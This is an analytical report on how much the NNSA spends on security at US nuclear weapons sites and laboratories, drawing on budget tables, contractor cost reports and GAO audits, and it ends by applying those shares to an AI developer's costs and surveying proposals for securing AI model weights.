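This table gives the department's FY2010 appropriations in millions of dollars and compares the sites' shares with those for FY2026 enacted funding.

| Site | Security 2010 | Weapons Activities 2010 | Share 2010 (%) | Share 2026 (%) | Growth in security | Growth in Weapons Activities |
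|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12 | 211.0 | 875.2 | 24.1 | 9.3 | +4% | +170% |
| Pantex | 135.6 | 534.5 | 25.4 | 15.4 | +33% | +119% |
| Livermore | 95.5 | 992.9 | 9.6 | 4.4 | +5% | +131% |
| Los Alamos | 108.0 | 1,299.2 | 8.3 | 3.6 | +45% | +234% |
| Sandia | 66.7 | 953.1 | 7.0 | 3.5 | +43% | +183% |
| Kansas City | 11.1 | 459.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 | +260% | +234% |
| Savannah River | 12.7 | 229.7 | 5.5 | 7.3 | +935% | +684% |

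Y-12's share changed the most, by nearly 15 percentage points, followed by Pantex's, by 10. Part of Y-12's fall may be a bookkeeping error. Its security funding rose by $48.0 million in FY2010 and then dropped by $63.0 million in the FY2011 request, while funding at Los Alamos fell by $41.8 million and then rose by $49.0 million. The security line included exactly $49.0 million of construction in FY2010, when Los Alamos was partway through a multiyear project to upgrade its access controls. The department may have listed that project's money under Y-12 by mistake.

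Moving the $49.0 million to Los Alamos gives FY2010 shares of 19.6 percent at Y-12 and 11.6 percent at Los Alamos. Both fit better with the shares for FY2009 and the FY2011 request, which were 19.4 and 17.8 percent at Y-12 and 10.8 and 9.6 percent at Los Alamos. After this correction, Y-12's share still changes the most, falling about 10 percentage points, but Pantex's changes almost as much.

Nevada is missing because its security money went through a federal site office, and the department gives only that office's total of $103.6 million, which also covers cybersecurity and other costs. Nevada's share would have been at most 30 percent even if the whole total had gone to security, and it was presumably lower. It is unclear whether the share has risen or fallen since then.

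Nearly all of the decline in the complex's overall security share happened within the sites, and very little came from money moving toward sites with low shares, such as Los Alamos. Security at the seven sites in the table fell from 12.0 percent of their combined Weapons Activities funding in FY2010 to 5.7 percent in FY2026. If each site had its FY2026 security share but the funding were still divided among the sites as in FY2010, the figure would be 5.9 percent.

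The fixed-cost explanation fits these figures better than it fits the one-year comparison. Weapons Activities funding at least doubled at Y-12, Pantex, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, while security funding grew far more slowly at all five. Livermore's security funding hardly grew, probably partly because NNSA was moving the site's most dangerous nuclear material elsewhere and planned to finish by the end of 2012. At Kansas City, which had no such material, security funding roughly kept pace with Weapons Activities funding. Sandia is harder to explain because it also specializes in non-nuclear parts, but its security share fell by half.

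Excluding the $49.0 million for construction, security funding at the five large sites grew by 32 percent in current dollars between FY2010 and FY2026. Consumer prices rose by roughly 50 percent over the same period, so this would be a cut of about 12 percent after inflation. But headquarters and Albuquerque now hold $180.9 million, while everything outside the seven sites, including Nevada, came to $128.5 million in FY2010. If NNSA has centralized purchases that sites used to make themselves, the real decline at the sites is smaller than it appears and may not exist.

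Y-12 is another test of how much the perimeter affects security spending. In 2010 the Department of Energy expected new uranium buildings to let it shrink the site's high-security area by 90 percent. The main processing plant is still unfinished, and Y-12's security funding rises by 4 percent in the FY2027 request. Any large saving would have to wait until the plant opens and NNSA moves the uranium out of the old buildings.

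## Laboratory accounts: security against the whole operating budget

The site shares divide a laboratory's security funding by its weapons funding alone, although its guards also protect people who work for other programs and customers. As a share of all DOE funding in the FY2026 enacted budget, Defense Nuclear Security was 3.1 percent at Los Alamos, 3.8 percent at Livermore and 3.0 percent at Sandia. Sandia also does a great deal of work for customers outside DOE, who pay part of its security costs. Including their money in both security spending and the total budget lowers Sandia's share to about 2.5 percent.

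### All DOE money at the three laboratories

The totals in this table are in millions of dollars and come from the Department of Energy's laboratory tables. Each ratio is a laboratory's Defense Nuclear Security funding divided by its total.

| Laboratory | Total, FY2025 enacted | Total, FY2026 enacted | Total, FY2027 request | Ratio 2025 (%) | Ratio 2026 (%) | Ratio 2027 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
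| Los Alamos | 4,986.0 | 5,125.3 | 6,753.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Livermore | 2,814.9 | 2,646.5 | 3,203.6 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Sandia | 3,563.7 | 3,205.3 | 3,976.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| All three | 11,364.6 | 10,977.0 | 13,933.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

In FY2026, security's share of each laboratory's whole operating budget is about 0.6 percentage points below its share of Weapons Activities. The difference is small because 84 to 87 percent of the laboratories' DOE funding is for weapons. Most of the rest is for nonproliferation, which received $377.4 million at Los Alamos, $296.5 million at Sandia and $250.8 million at Livermore. Los Alamos also received $280.9 million for environmental cleanup.

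Total DOE funding is a better denominator than weapons funding, because NNSA's security line protects the whole laboratory and other DOE programs mostly don't fund security there. In FY2026 the Office of Science, which funds DOE's basic research, gave the three laboratories $196.8 million, none of it for security, according to the Department of Energy's *Funding by Site Detail*. The cleanup program did have its own security line at Los Alamos, with $5.0 million in FY2025 and $1.0 million in FY2026, but including it would raise that laboratory's ratio by at most 0.1 percentage points.

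Sandia's security line probably includes the Physical Security Center of Excellence, and Livermore's probably includes the central management of Argus, since NNSA funds both from its physical security budget. Both serve the whole complex, and NNSA does not give separate amounts for them, so the two laboratories may spend somewhat less on their own protection than the table shows.

Other lines in the laboratory tables have security-related names but don't fund protection of the laboratory. Sandia received $83.9 million in FY2026 for Secure Transportation Asset, a program that protects convoys. That was nearly as much as it received for its own security. Livermore received $22.8 million from DOE's office for cybersecurity, energy security and emergency response, which works on threats to the country's energy supply.

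The totals are budgets rather than actual spending, and they appear to leave out the 2025 reconciliation money. The Department of Energy also revises them. Its *FY 2026 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2025) put Livermore's FY2025 total at $2,679.0 million, and a year later the figure was 5 percent higher. That revision lowers the laboratory's FY2025 ratio from 3.4 to 3.3 percent, so small year-to-year changes don't mean much.

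### How outside customers pay for security

The laboratories also sell their expertise to the military, intelligence agencies and others. DOE calls these jobs Strategic Partnership Projects, and the customers pay for security through full cost recovery. NNSA's rules work like this:

1. NNSA pays directly for the base program, the ordinary guards, barriers and clearances that the laboratory needs for its DOE missions.
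2. The laboratory charges each outside customer an allocable portion of the base program's cost, in addition to the cost of the project itself.
3. If a project has unusual requirements, such as dedicated guards over a long period, the laboratory bills that customer for them directly.

The Defense Nuclear Security line shows only the money appropriated directly for the base program. For FY2026, Sandia had $95.2 million in enacted direct funding, and NNSA expected it to recover another $26.9 million from customers. The appropriation therefore left out 22 percent of the base program's total cost of about $122 million. The $26.9 million estimate dates from the budget request, but it is probably still reasonable because Congress funded the complex-wide security line at the requested amount. Charges for unusual requirements are apparently not included in the total.

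Information technology and cybersecurity have a separate recovery. The next table gives both for FY2026, in millions of dollars. The direct amounts are enacted, and the recoveries are NNSA's estimates.

| Laboratory | Security, direct | Security, recovered | Recovered portion (%) | IT and cybersecurity, direct | IT and cybersecurity, recovered | All four amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | 95.2 | 26.9 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 17.0 | 202.1 |
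| Livermore | 100.6 | 12.5 | 11.0 | 84.4 | 4.8 | 202.3 |
| Los Alamos | 156.3 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 40.8 | 1.9 | 204.0 |

The three totals are almost identical, probably by coincidence, and each includes ordinary office computing. But the table shows that the direct security line can be misleading for comparing laboratories. Los Alamos has 64 percent more direct security money than Sandia. The gap falls to 32 percent after adding the recoveries and nearly disappears when all computing is included.

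### Adding the outside work to the denominator

If security spending includes what outside customers pay for security, the total budget should include all the money from those customers. DOE's laboratory tables leave that money out, so the best available totals come from charts by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group. Its *Sandia National Laboratories FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request* estimates outside work at $1.6 billion a year, for a total of $4.8 billion in FY2026. Its *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request* estimates outside work at $225 million a year, for a total of $5.4 billion.

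Both totals add an estimate of outside work to DOE's own figures, so only the estimate is in doubt. The group bases it on past years and uses the same amount for FY2025, FY2026 and FY2027. If the estimate for Sandia were off by up to $400 million in either direction, the lab's FY2026 ratio would be between 2.3 and 2.8 percent.

The amount of Livermore's outside work is unconfirmed, but it can be roughly estimated from the $12.5 million the lab recovered from customers for security. If customers paid for security at the same rate per dollar of work as DOE, that recovery would imply about $330 million of outside work. But customers seem to pay only about 57 percent of DOE's rate at Sandia and 73 percent at Los Alamos. If Livermore's customers get a similar discount, its outside work would be $450 million to $580 million. The ratios below use the full range, $330 million to $580 million, and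 all include the recovered security money.

| Laboratory | FY2026 total with outside work ($ million) | FY2025 enacted (%) | FY2026 enacted (%) | FY2027 request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | about 5,350 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Livermore | about 2,980 to 3,230 | 3.0 to 3.3 | 3.5 to 3.8 | 3.1 to 3.3 |
| Sandia | about 4,810 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Security's share of the whole FY2026 operating budget has an upper limit of 3.8 percent at Los Alamos, 4.2 percent at Sandia and between 6.3 and 6.8 percent at Livermore. These limits count the whole Information Technology and Cybersecurity line and its recoveries as security spending.

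It is unclear why outside customers pay a lower rate. At Sandia they account for a third of the estimated budget but pay for 22 percent of the base security program, or 1.7 cents per dollar of outside work, compared with 3.0 cents per dollar of DOE money. At Los Alamos the rates are 2.2 and 3.1 cents. The laboratories may apply the charge to only part of a project's cost, such as labor, and exclude large purchases. Customers with the most sensitive projects may also pay more through direct bills. Or Nuclear Watch's estimate of outside work may be too high. For the two rates to match at Sandia, outside work would have to be about $900 million instead of $1.6 billion.

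### The older offset for reimbursable work

Starting with the FY2002 budget, DOE included these charges in its security total and then subtracted what it expected customers to pay. The restated department-wide total for FY2001, for example, was $922.1 million before this offset and $882.8 million after it.

At the weapons sites, charges to customers made up $28.9 million of the restated $394.7 million for FY2001, or 7.3 percent. For FY2026, NNSA expected to recover $51.2 million, or 3.9 percent of the security line plus recoveries. Customers' share has fallen by nearly half, probably because weapons work has grown faster than outside work, though a change in the charging rules could have the same effect. The year NNSA dropped the charges from its security line is unconfirmed.

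### Earlier years

For FY2024, DOE's enacted totals were $4,917.2 million at Los Alamos, $2,537.7 million at Livermore and $3,325.1 million at Sandia. The laboratories' security amounts for that year are unconfirmed. If they were the same as in FY2025, security would have been 2.9, 3.6 and 2.8 percent of those totals, respectively. The actual shares were probably slightly lower, since the national security line was 4 percent smaller in FY2024 than in FY2025.

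A rougher comparison is possible with FY2010, when security was between 7.0 and 9.6 percent of Weapons Activities funding at the three laboratories. Its share of their total DOE funding, the ratio used here, was lower because that total was larger. Even if weapons work had been only half of each laboratory's DOE funding, the ratios would have been 4.2 percent at Los Alamos, 4.8 percent at Livermore and 3.5 percent at Sandia, all higher than in FY2026. Security has clearly become a smaller part of these laboratories' budgets since FY2010, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

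Contractors' own cost records go back further. The Department of Energy's *Support Cost By Functional Activity Summary Report* covers all contractor spending, regardless of who funded it, so it is the closest match to a whole operating budget. It groups the three laboratories with Kansas City, Nevada, Pantex, Y-12 and two naval reactor laboratories. The percentages are calculated from the report's dollar amounts, which are in millions.

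| Fiscal year | Total cost, NNSA sites | Security cost, NNSA sites | Security (%), NNSA sites | Security (%), Office of Science sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 8,777.0 | 440.3 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 2005 | 9,260.9 | 485.3 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 2006 | 9,198.3 | 509.3 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| 2007 | 9,171.5 | 492.6 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| 2008 | 9,399.2 | 524.8 | 5.6 | 1.5 |

These percentages are not directly comparable with recent budgets because they are based on the security costs that contractors recorded. In FY2026, Defense Nuclear Security was 5.5 percent of all DOE funding at the seven weapons sites in the group, nearly the same as the 5.6 percent for FY2008. But contractors recorded only $524.8 million in security costs in FY2008, while Congress provided $899.5 million for the security line. With the appropriation as the numerator, the FY2008 ratio would have been about 9.6 percent.

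Several differences could explain the gap. The contractors' figures for support activities exclude construction. They may also count cybersecurity as an information service, while the security line that year apparently included it. Some sites had a separate guard company, and the Department of Energy notes that only some reports included that company's costs. The table is therefore useful for tracking the trend within those five years and for comparing NNSA with the Office of Science, but not for measuring change since then.

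An earlier edition, the Department of Energy's *Support Cost By Functional Activity Report*, gives figures from before Congress created the security line. Security at 28 contractors across all parts of DOE cost $471.2 million in FY2000 and $705.4 million in FY2004. This 50 percent increase was the largest in dollars of any of the report's 22 support categories. DOE attributed it to the September 2001 attacks and the emphasis on homeland security that followed. Security's share of the contractors' total costs rose from about 3.3 to 3.9 percent.

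DOE headquarters had not verified those figures, and the department doubted that their overall accuracy could exceed 90 to 95 percent. It considered them good enough for following one site over time but not necessarily for comparing sites.

### Protective costs in the overhead pools

Most guard costs moved from overhead to direct funding in FY2001, but a laboratory can still pay for other protective work through overhead. Suppose a laboratory does $1,000 million of direct work and has $300 million in overhead, including $20 million for protective work. It adds 30 cents of overhead to each dollar of direct work, so a warhead study with $10 million in direct costs costs its sponsor $13 million. About $200,000 of that pays for protection, but the budget lists the full $13 million as warhead research.

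The support categories in DOE's cost reports suggest where such work could be:

| Support category | Protective work it may include | Cost at NNSA sites, FY2008 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Information services | Security of business networks and software | 436.8 |
| Safety and health | Emergency preparedness, fire protection | 337.9 |
| Facilities management | Locks, alarms and secure rooms in remodeled buildings | 252.7 |
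| Human resources | Screening of job applicants | 102.0 |
| Procurement | Checks on suppliers | 71.4 |

DOE's definitions place emergency preparedness and fire protection under safety and health. The other examples are plausible guesses. A laboratory may also charge some of this work directly to a program, so some of it may not be overhead.

NNSA's contractors spent $3,517.7 million on support other than security in FY2008. If 5 percent of that was protective, a figure chosen only for illustration, it came to about $176 million, and counting it as security would have raised security's share of total costs from 5.6 to 7.5 percent.

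Public tables can't settle the question because they list spending by purpose, such as a warhead or a research program, and don't show what goes into a laboratory's indirect cost pools. The Department of Energy says support costs "lose their identity" in the formal accounts once contractors distribute them among programs. According to GAO, the laboratories also draw the line between direct and indirect costs in different places, so one laboratory's pool may include work that another charges directly.

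DOE's support cost reports partly avoid this problem by recording each cost before it is distributed. The FY2004 edition has a chapter for each contractor, including the three weapons laboratories, and those chapters are the most promising source for each laboratory's ratio in that period. But the contractors had to use judgment in dividing costs among categories, so the full cost of a network engineer who spends one day a week on security could easily be recorded under information services.

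### Laboratories without nuclear weapons work

The Office of Science has its own safeguards and security budget line for its ten laboratories and a few other sites. Argonne in Illinois, Brookhaven in New York and Lawrence Berkeley in California make a good comparison because weapons money was less than 1.5 percent of DOE funding at each in FY2026. The amounts are enacted funding in millions of dollars, and the ratios use all DOE funding at the laboratory as the denominator.

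| Laboratory | All DOE funding | Security as listed | Ratio as listed (%) | Ratio with unassigned money (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne | 910.2 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Brookhaven | 740.7 | 14.7 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Lawrence Berkeley | 1,034.0 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Because the Department of Energy does not assign $84.8 million of the $190.0 million security line to any site, the last column divides that money in proportion to the listed amounts. Some of it could be for central services, so the true ratios are probably between the two columns.

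The listed amount for each of the three laboratories is the same in FY2025, FY2026 and the FY2027 request. The whole line is due to grow by $12.5 million in FY2027, to $202.5 million, with all of the increase in the unassigned money, according to the Department of Energy's *Funding by Congressional Control*. The listed amounts therefore look like fixed allotments that DOE supplements later, which is a good reason not to rely on them alone.

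As listed, security accounts for 1.2 percent of the three science laboratories' combined DOE funding and 3.2 percent of the three weapons laboratories'. NNSA also lists unassigned security money under headquarters and Albuquerque. With unassigned money divided the same way, the shares are 2.2 percent for the science laboratories and 3.8 percent for the weapons laboratories. The share of DOE funding spent on security is therefore between 1.7 and 2.6 times as high at the weapons laboratories as at the science laboratories.

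The real difference is wider, because the science line covers cybersecurity and Defense Nuclear Security does not. The Department of Energy expects the science line to support nearly 550 physical security staff and 170 cybersecurity professionals across 13 laboratories and other sites in FY2027. NNSA has more than 2,200 guards, not counting its other security staff.

A laboratory's size also has a large effect on these ratios. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, which does fusion research, had only $106.3 million in DOE funding in FY2026. Its listed security money was $4.5 million, less than a twentieth of Sandia's, but that was 4.3 percent of its budget, a higher ratio than at any of the three weapons laboratories. Oak Ridge, the largest science laboratory, had $31.7 million in listed security money, but that was only 1.4 percent of its budget.

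## Audits: what investigators found when they tried to trace security costs

Auditors with access to contractors' financial data also had trouble isolating the cost of security. In the most detailed case, Los Alamos spent $433 million on its classified computer network over eight years, including $45 million to $112 million for security, depending on which projects are counted. Across the complex, contractors recorded security costs equal to only 58 to 68 percent of the security budget line in the five years for which the two can be compared. NNSA is building a common reporting system that could help explain some of these gaps, but as of July 2025 it had no plans to add up costs that span multiple programs.

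### The classified network at Los Alamos

Los Alamos keeps secret weapons data on a separate network of about 3,900 computers and devices. After several security lapses there, a House committee asked GAO to examine the network's protection and cost. GAO's *Information Security* (2009) used the laboratory's financial data for FY2001 to FY2008, in millions of constant 2009 dollars. The last column shows core cybersecurity spending as a share of the yearly total.

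| Fiscal year | Core cybersecurity | Special security projects | Network expansion | Supercomputing | Total | Core share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 15.0 | 19.7 | 16.2 |
| 2002 | 10.3 | 2.7 | 0 | 51.4 | 64.5 | 16.0 |
| 2003 | 9.0 | 2.2 | 0 | 53.7 | 64.9 | 13.8 |
| 2004 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 0 | 23.5 | 30.2 | 17.0 |
| 2005 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 21.6 | 31.4 | 60.4 | 8.1 |
| 2006 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 13.5 | 48.4 | 68.3 | 5.1 |
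| 2007 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 6.2 | 31.9 | 45.6 | 10.0 |
| 2008 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 6.7 | 66.3 | 80.3 | 5.5 |
| Total | 45.0 | 19.0 | 48.0 | 321.6 | 433.6 | 10.4 |

The core program, which covers security plans, defenses at the edge of the network, control of system settings, and training, is clearly security. Its share of the total depends heavily on when Los Alamos buys supercomputers. In FY2008 the laboratory spent $51.5 million on one, Roadrunner. The purchase helped push the core share down to 5.5 percent, even though core spending had barely changed from the year before.

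The network expansion is harder to categorize. Every high-profile security incident at the laboratory had involved removable disks or drives, so Los Alamos moved more of its secret data onto the network. The project was undertaken for security, but it also added ordinary computing capacity that weapons scientists use every day. The *Mies Executive Summary and Report* (2005), a review of security across NNSA, listed the shortage of classified networks and terminals among the agency's cybersecurity weaknesses, which supports counting the expansion as security spending. The core program and special projects total $64 million, or 15 percent of network spending over the eight years. Including the expansion raises the total to $112 million, or 26 percent.

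The money came mainly from two NNSA sources, the weapons simulation program and the office of the chief information officer. The expansion also drew on the laboratory's infrastructure funds and on $40 million that Congress provided in FY2005 and FY2006. GAO reported that the work began in FY2003, but the table shows no expansion spending until FY2005. The early costs may have stayed in the infrastructure accounts.

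NNSA gave Los Alamos $15 million for cybersecurity in FY2007, covering both classified and unclassified systems. That year the laboratory spent $7.5 million on core cybersecurity and special projects for the classified network. The audit total for protecting the unclassified network was more than $51 million from 2001 to 2007, according to Nextgov's *Network at Los Alamos vulnerable to attacks* (2008), or an average of about $7.3 million a year. Adding that average to the classified spending gives $14.8 million, close to the FY2007 budget.

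The amounts match only roughly, because the unclassified figure is an average and the classified figure is in 2009 dollars. Still, the match suggests that NNSA's cybersecurity money paid for protection in the narrow sense, while the expansion and the supercomputers had other funding. If so, the cybersecurity budget leaves out the largest project that Los Alamos undertook for security reasons.

The laboratory asked for more than $17 million in FY2007, and in FY2008 it asked for $27 million and received $18 million. It considered the funding inadequate. NNSA replied that the requests exceeded available resources and that it had weighed risks at each site and across the complex. Nextgov reported that NNSA had earlier criticized the laboratory's requests for the unclassified network as "prepared on an ad hoc basis." But DOE's oversight office found in 2007 that NNSA lacked a formal, risk-based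 process for dividing cybersecurity money among sites. Both criticisms could be right. If so, the budgets for those years are weak evidence of what adequate protection would have cost.

### Contractors' records against the budget line

The next table uses DOE's support cost reports to make a similar check for the whole complex. It shows the security costs recorded by contractors at NNSA sites beside the budget figures for security in Weapons Activities, in millions of current dollars. The FY2000 budget figure is DOE's reconstruction, the next two are restated amounts, and the last two are enacted amounts.

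| Fiscal year | Recorded by contractors | Security line | Recorded costs as a percentage of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 265.6 | 393.8 | 67 |
| 2001 | 279.7 | 411.4 | 68 |
| 2002 | 346.5 | 554.4 | 62 |
| 2007 | 492.6 | 761.2 | 65 |
| 2008 | 524.8 | 899.5 | 58 |

The FY2007 and FY2008 comparisons are the least certain, since GAO later found that sites' support costs since 2007 "are not fully known."

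In FY2007, the total for the contractors' security category was $268.6 million lower than the budget line. Cybersecurity should not explain the gap, because the Department of Energy defined the category to include it, along with the security costs of moving weapons and nuclear material. If contractors followed the definitions, their category covered more than the budget line did.

A more likely cause of the FY2008 gap is that some guard companies were missing from the reports. The department's list of reporting contractors for that year names only one guard company, Wackenhut at Savannah River, a site it groups with the cleanup sites. If separate companies guarded Y-12 and Nevada and did not report, the NNSA total would leave out their costs. Guards made up 54 percent of the later version of the FY2003 weapons security request. If they accounted for the same share of FY2010 security funding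 at those two sites, they would have cost up to $170 million, or 45 percent of the FY2008 gap.

Besides the exclusion of construction, several smaller differences lower the contractors' total:

- Contractors report all maintenance in its own category, which presumably includes repairs to cameras and alarms.
- Some of the budget line pays for work that NNSA buys through headquarters, and the site contractors may not record it.
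- Contractors record costs when they do the work, which can be a year or more after Congress provides the money. In FY2002 the budget line grew by $143.0 million and recorded costs by $66.8 million. Recorded costs then grew by another $50.0 million in FY2003.

The real gap is wider than the table shows, because the contractors' total includes two naval reactor laboratories that the weapons security line does not fund. Public totals don't show how much of the gap each cause accounts for.

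The contractors' figures also changed after publication. The Department of Energy first reported FY2004 security costs of $411.7 million at the NNSA sites, and a later edition raised the figure by $28.6 million, or 7 percent. The other 21 support categories did not change. The sites' total costs also rose, so the department may have added security costs it had initially left out, but the reason is unconfirmed.

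Audits of particular parts of the security budget are also hard to match with the budget figures. In 2003 DOE's Office of Inspector General reviewed the guard forces at a group of sites. It expected their costs to exceed $251 million that fiscal year once all positions were filled, an increase of 67 percent. The initial FY2003 request for guards at the weapons sites was almost the same, at $252.6 million. This is probably a coincidence, because the Inspector General covered only certain sites, some of which may have been outside the weapons budget, and assumed no vacancies.

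Auditors had no plan to compare with spending on fences, sensors and other security equipment. Congress has required NNSA to submit an annual five-year plan for physical security infrastructure since 2008, but NNSA had not completed one by 2016, according to a GAO review covered in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2016). NNSA had asked Sandia in 2009 to assess the condition of this equipment across the sites, but the results were not detailed enough to use.

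### Why contractors book the same cost differently

Federal cost accounting standards require each contractor to treat similar costs consistently, but allow contractors to differ in which costs they charge directly to a program and which they put in overhead.

Whether a contractor books a cost as direct or indirect often depends on how closely it tracks that cost. Electricity is usually indirect, but a laboratory can charge it directly if it installs a meter in a building that only one program uses. The same applies to security. This table shows how two hypothetical contractors could book identical work.

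| Cost | Contractor A | Contractor B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at a building with one program | Charges NNSA's security program | Charges the program in the building |
| Badge office | Charges NNSA's security program | Combines it with reception and parking, and bills every department |
| Technician for classified computers | Charges the hours to cybersecurity | Includes the hours in a general computing fee |

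All three costs show up as security at contractor A, and none do at contractor B. If each were $1 million a year, A would appear to spend $3 million more on security without providing any more of it. The cost of the guard is the least likely of the three to distort the comparison in practice, because NNSA has paid for most guards directly since FY2001.

GAO's *Department of Energy* (2005) found large differences in how DOE laboratories accounted for indirect costs. It examined changes in support costs between FY2000 and FY2004 at five large laboratories, including the three weapons laboratories, using their indirect cost rates, DOE's support cost reports and earlier audits. One contractor had 4 major indirect pools and another had 12. The number of major service centers, which bill other departments for services such as computing, ranged from 6 to 14. GAO concluded that indirect rates could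 not be compared across laboratories. It excluded security from its comparison of support costs because the laboratories treated security as a direct cost once it had its own budget line, so the audit explains the accounting problem but does not measure it for security.

Shared categories reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Reviewers found that Sandia had put $8.8 million of maintenance under facilities management and $1.1 million of facilities management under maintenance. Livermore moved $15 million between the same two categories. DOE's guidance consisted mainly of ten pages of definitions for 22 categories. The security definition lists computer security under information security but also has a separate entry for cybersecurity. This overlap wouldn't change the security total, but it could make the split between information security and cybersecurity unreliable.

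Later reviews reached similar conclusions. In 2006, the DOE Office of Inspector General found that contractors did not collect their computing support costs in a way that made federal oversight easy. In 2013, GAO found that the three weapons laboratories still had these differences.

The cost of responding to a security lapse can also end up outside the security budget. In July 2004, Los Alamos stopped almost all work after a series of safety and security incidents. It charged $8 million in staff costs for the first two days to overhead. Once staff began assessing and reducing the risks, it charged their costs to the programs that benefited. In March 2006, after another GAO review, NNSA told Los Alamos and six other contractor-run facilities to use separate cost codes for any future shutdown so that they could report actual direct and indirect costs (GAO).

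### NNSA's common financial reporting

In 2013 GAO told Congress that DOE lacked reliable department-wide data for identifying the costs of its activities. The defense authorization act for FY2017 then required NNSA to set up common financial reporting by December 2020. The system lets contractors keep their own accounts and translates the results:

1. Each contractor records costs by project and type of expense, as before.
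2. Managers at the site match each project to a category in NNSA's shared list of work, and the contractor matches each expense to a standard cost type.
3. The contractor sends the matched data every month to an NNSA system called CostEX.
4. NNSA's program offices use the data to compare costs across sites.

This could solve much of the badge office problem. Contractor B could still bill every department, but it would report badge costs under the same heading as contractor A. It would first have to separate those costs from reception and parking, and two managers could split them differently. Matching costs to headings depends on professional judgment, so GAO asked NNSA to check the matches.

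By April 2025 NNSA had held review meetings with contractors at Kansas City, Los Alamos, Nevada, Sandia and Savannah River, but it had not scheduled one for Pantex, according to GAO. NNSA officials blamed staff time and logistics. The meetings had also moved online because of a travel freeze.

Contractors that work for NNSA but report to other parts of DOE were a separate obstacle. GAO reported in 2022 that Office of Science officials doubted the standard data would be comparable across programs or useful to them. Some of their contractors did not report complete data. DOE settled the dispute in January 2025 by changing its financial handbook to require every management and operating contractor doing NNSA work to report its costs, including indirect costs, monthly through CostEX from October 1, 2025. Whether all of them do so is unconfirmed.

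GAO has made 28 recommendations on the system since FY2019. By July 2025, DOE and NNSA had fully carried out 11 and partly carried out nine, and NNSA had not acted on the other eight. GAO had asked six NNSA offices, including the one that manages Defense Nuclear Security, to assess how they used the data and to plan their full participation. The offices discussed this informally and kept no record of their assessments.

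GAO's most relevant recommendation here is to include crosscutting costs in program totals. NNSA officials told GAO that this was "infeasible" because of the staff and logistics needed to define, track and update such costs every year for all programs and contractors. GAO still considers it necessary. NNSA's objection is reasonable for all programs at once but seems weaker for security alone, which already has its own office, budget line and standard elements. Even a one-year study at two sites would give some idea of how much security spending falls outside that budget line.

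A complete system would mainly help people inside the government, because NNSA shares the data with its own offices through an internal platform. Published audits of contractors' costs can also take years. In March 2026, more than seven years after the end of FY2018, the Inspector General published *Consolidated Nuclear Security, LLC's Statement of Cost Incurred and Claimed*, an audit of $5.87 billion in costs at Pantex and Y-12 from FY2016 to FY2018.

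### Which errors an outside reader can correct

Double counting is the easiest error to fix, because it usually comes from adding totals that overlap, and checking their definitions first is usually enough to avoid it. For example, the FY2008 security line apparently already includes cybersecurity, so adding a separate cybersecurity amount would count it twice. Adding Secure Transportation Asset to the contractors' recorded costs would cause a similar overlap, since their security category includes secure transport. Guard costs can also be counted twice if a site's main contractor reports them and someone adds the guard company's own figures.

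Outsiders can correct for omitted costs only if another public record gives the amount. NNSA publishes an estimate of charges to outside customers, for example. Outsiders learn of other omissions by chance. According to GAO, Sandia's contractor documented $38 million in savings in FY2004 and spent $14 million of it on changes to meet DOE's new security threat standard. That $14 million may not appear in the security appropriation, and outsiders cannot tell how often other sites did the same.

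Outsiders can't divide costs that serve both security and another purpose, and auditors with the laboratory's financial data didn't try to. GAO listed the $48 million network expansion at Los Alamos separately and did not estimate how much of it was for security. An outsider can only give a range for security's share of the network's cost, from 15 percent if none of the expansion counts as security to 26 percent if all of it does. Using the midpoint would imply that half of the expansion was for security, and the laboratory's figures don't support that split over any other.

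## Applying the nuclear percentages to an AI developer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had operating costs of about $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If it devoted the same share of those costs to security as NNSA does in its enacted FY2026 budget, it would have spent about $1.1 billion that quarter on the equivalent of Defense Nuclear Security, or $1.4 billion including cybersecurity. Counting only the work that protects information, and excluding most computing costs, could reduce the amount to about $100 million. No AI developer appears to publish its security spending, so these amounts can't be compared with an actual budget.

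### Who has compared the two

People who compare AI developers with nuclear weapons laboratories mostly write about attackers, controls and institutions. None of them appears to have converted the weapons complex's security budget into a spending target for an AI company.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, is the usual starting point. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's consent. The report covers 38 distinct attack methods and defines five security levels, according to a summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, from Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A developer at level 1 can fend off amateurs. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, explains that level 3 is meant to protect against cybercrime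 syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is meant for a developer that is a priority target of a foreign state.

Weapons laboratories have to plan for attackers at the top of that scale. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that AI projects need security at levels 4 and 5 to protect against determined states. It proposes a US-led partnership in which the national security community would run physical, cyber and personnel security at the computing clusters. The government might then pay for much of that protection, as it does at the weapons sites, in which case the developer's own security budget would understate the total.

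*AI Security Priorities* (2026) estimates that AI companies could reach level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three years through private investment. Level 5 would take at least five years and need active support from national security agencies. The think tank IFP has published a proposal for a national "sprint" toward level 5.

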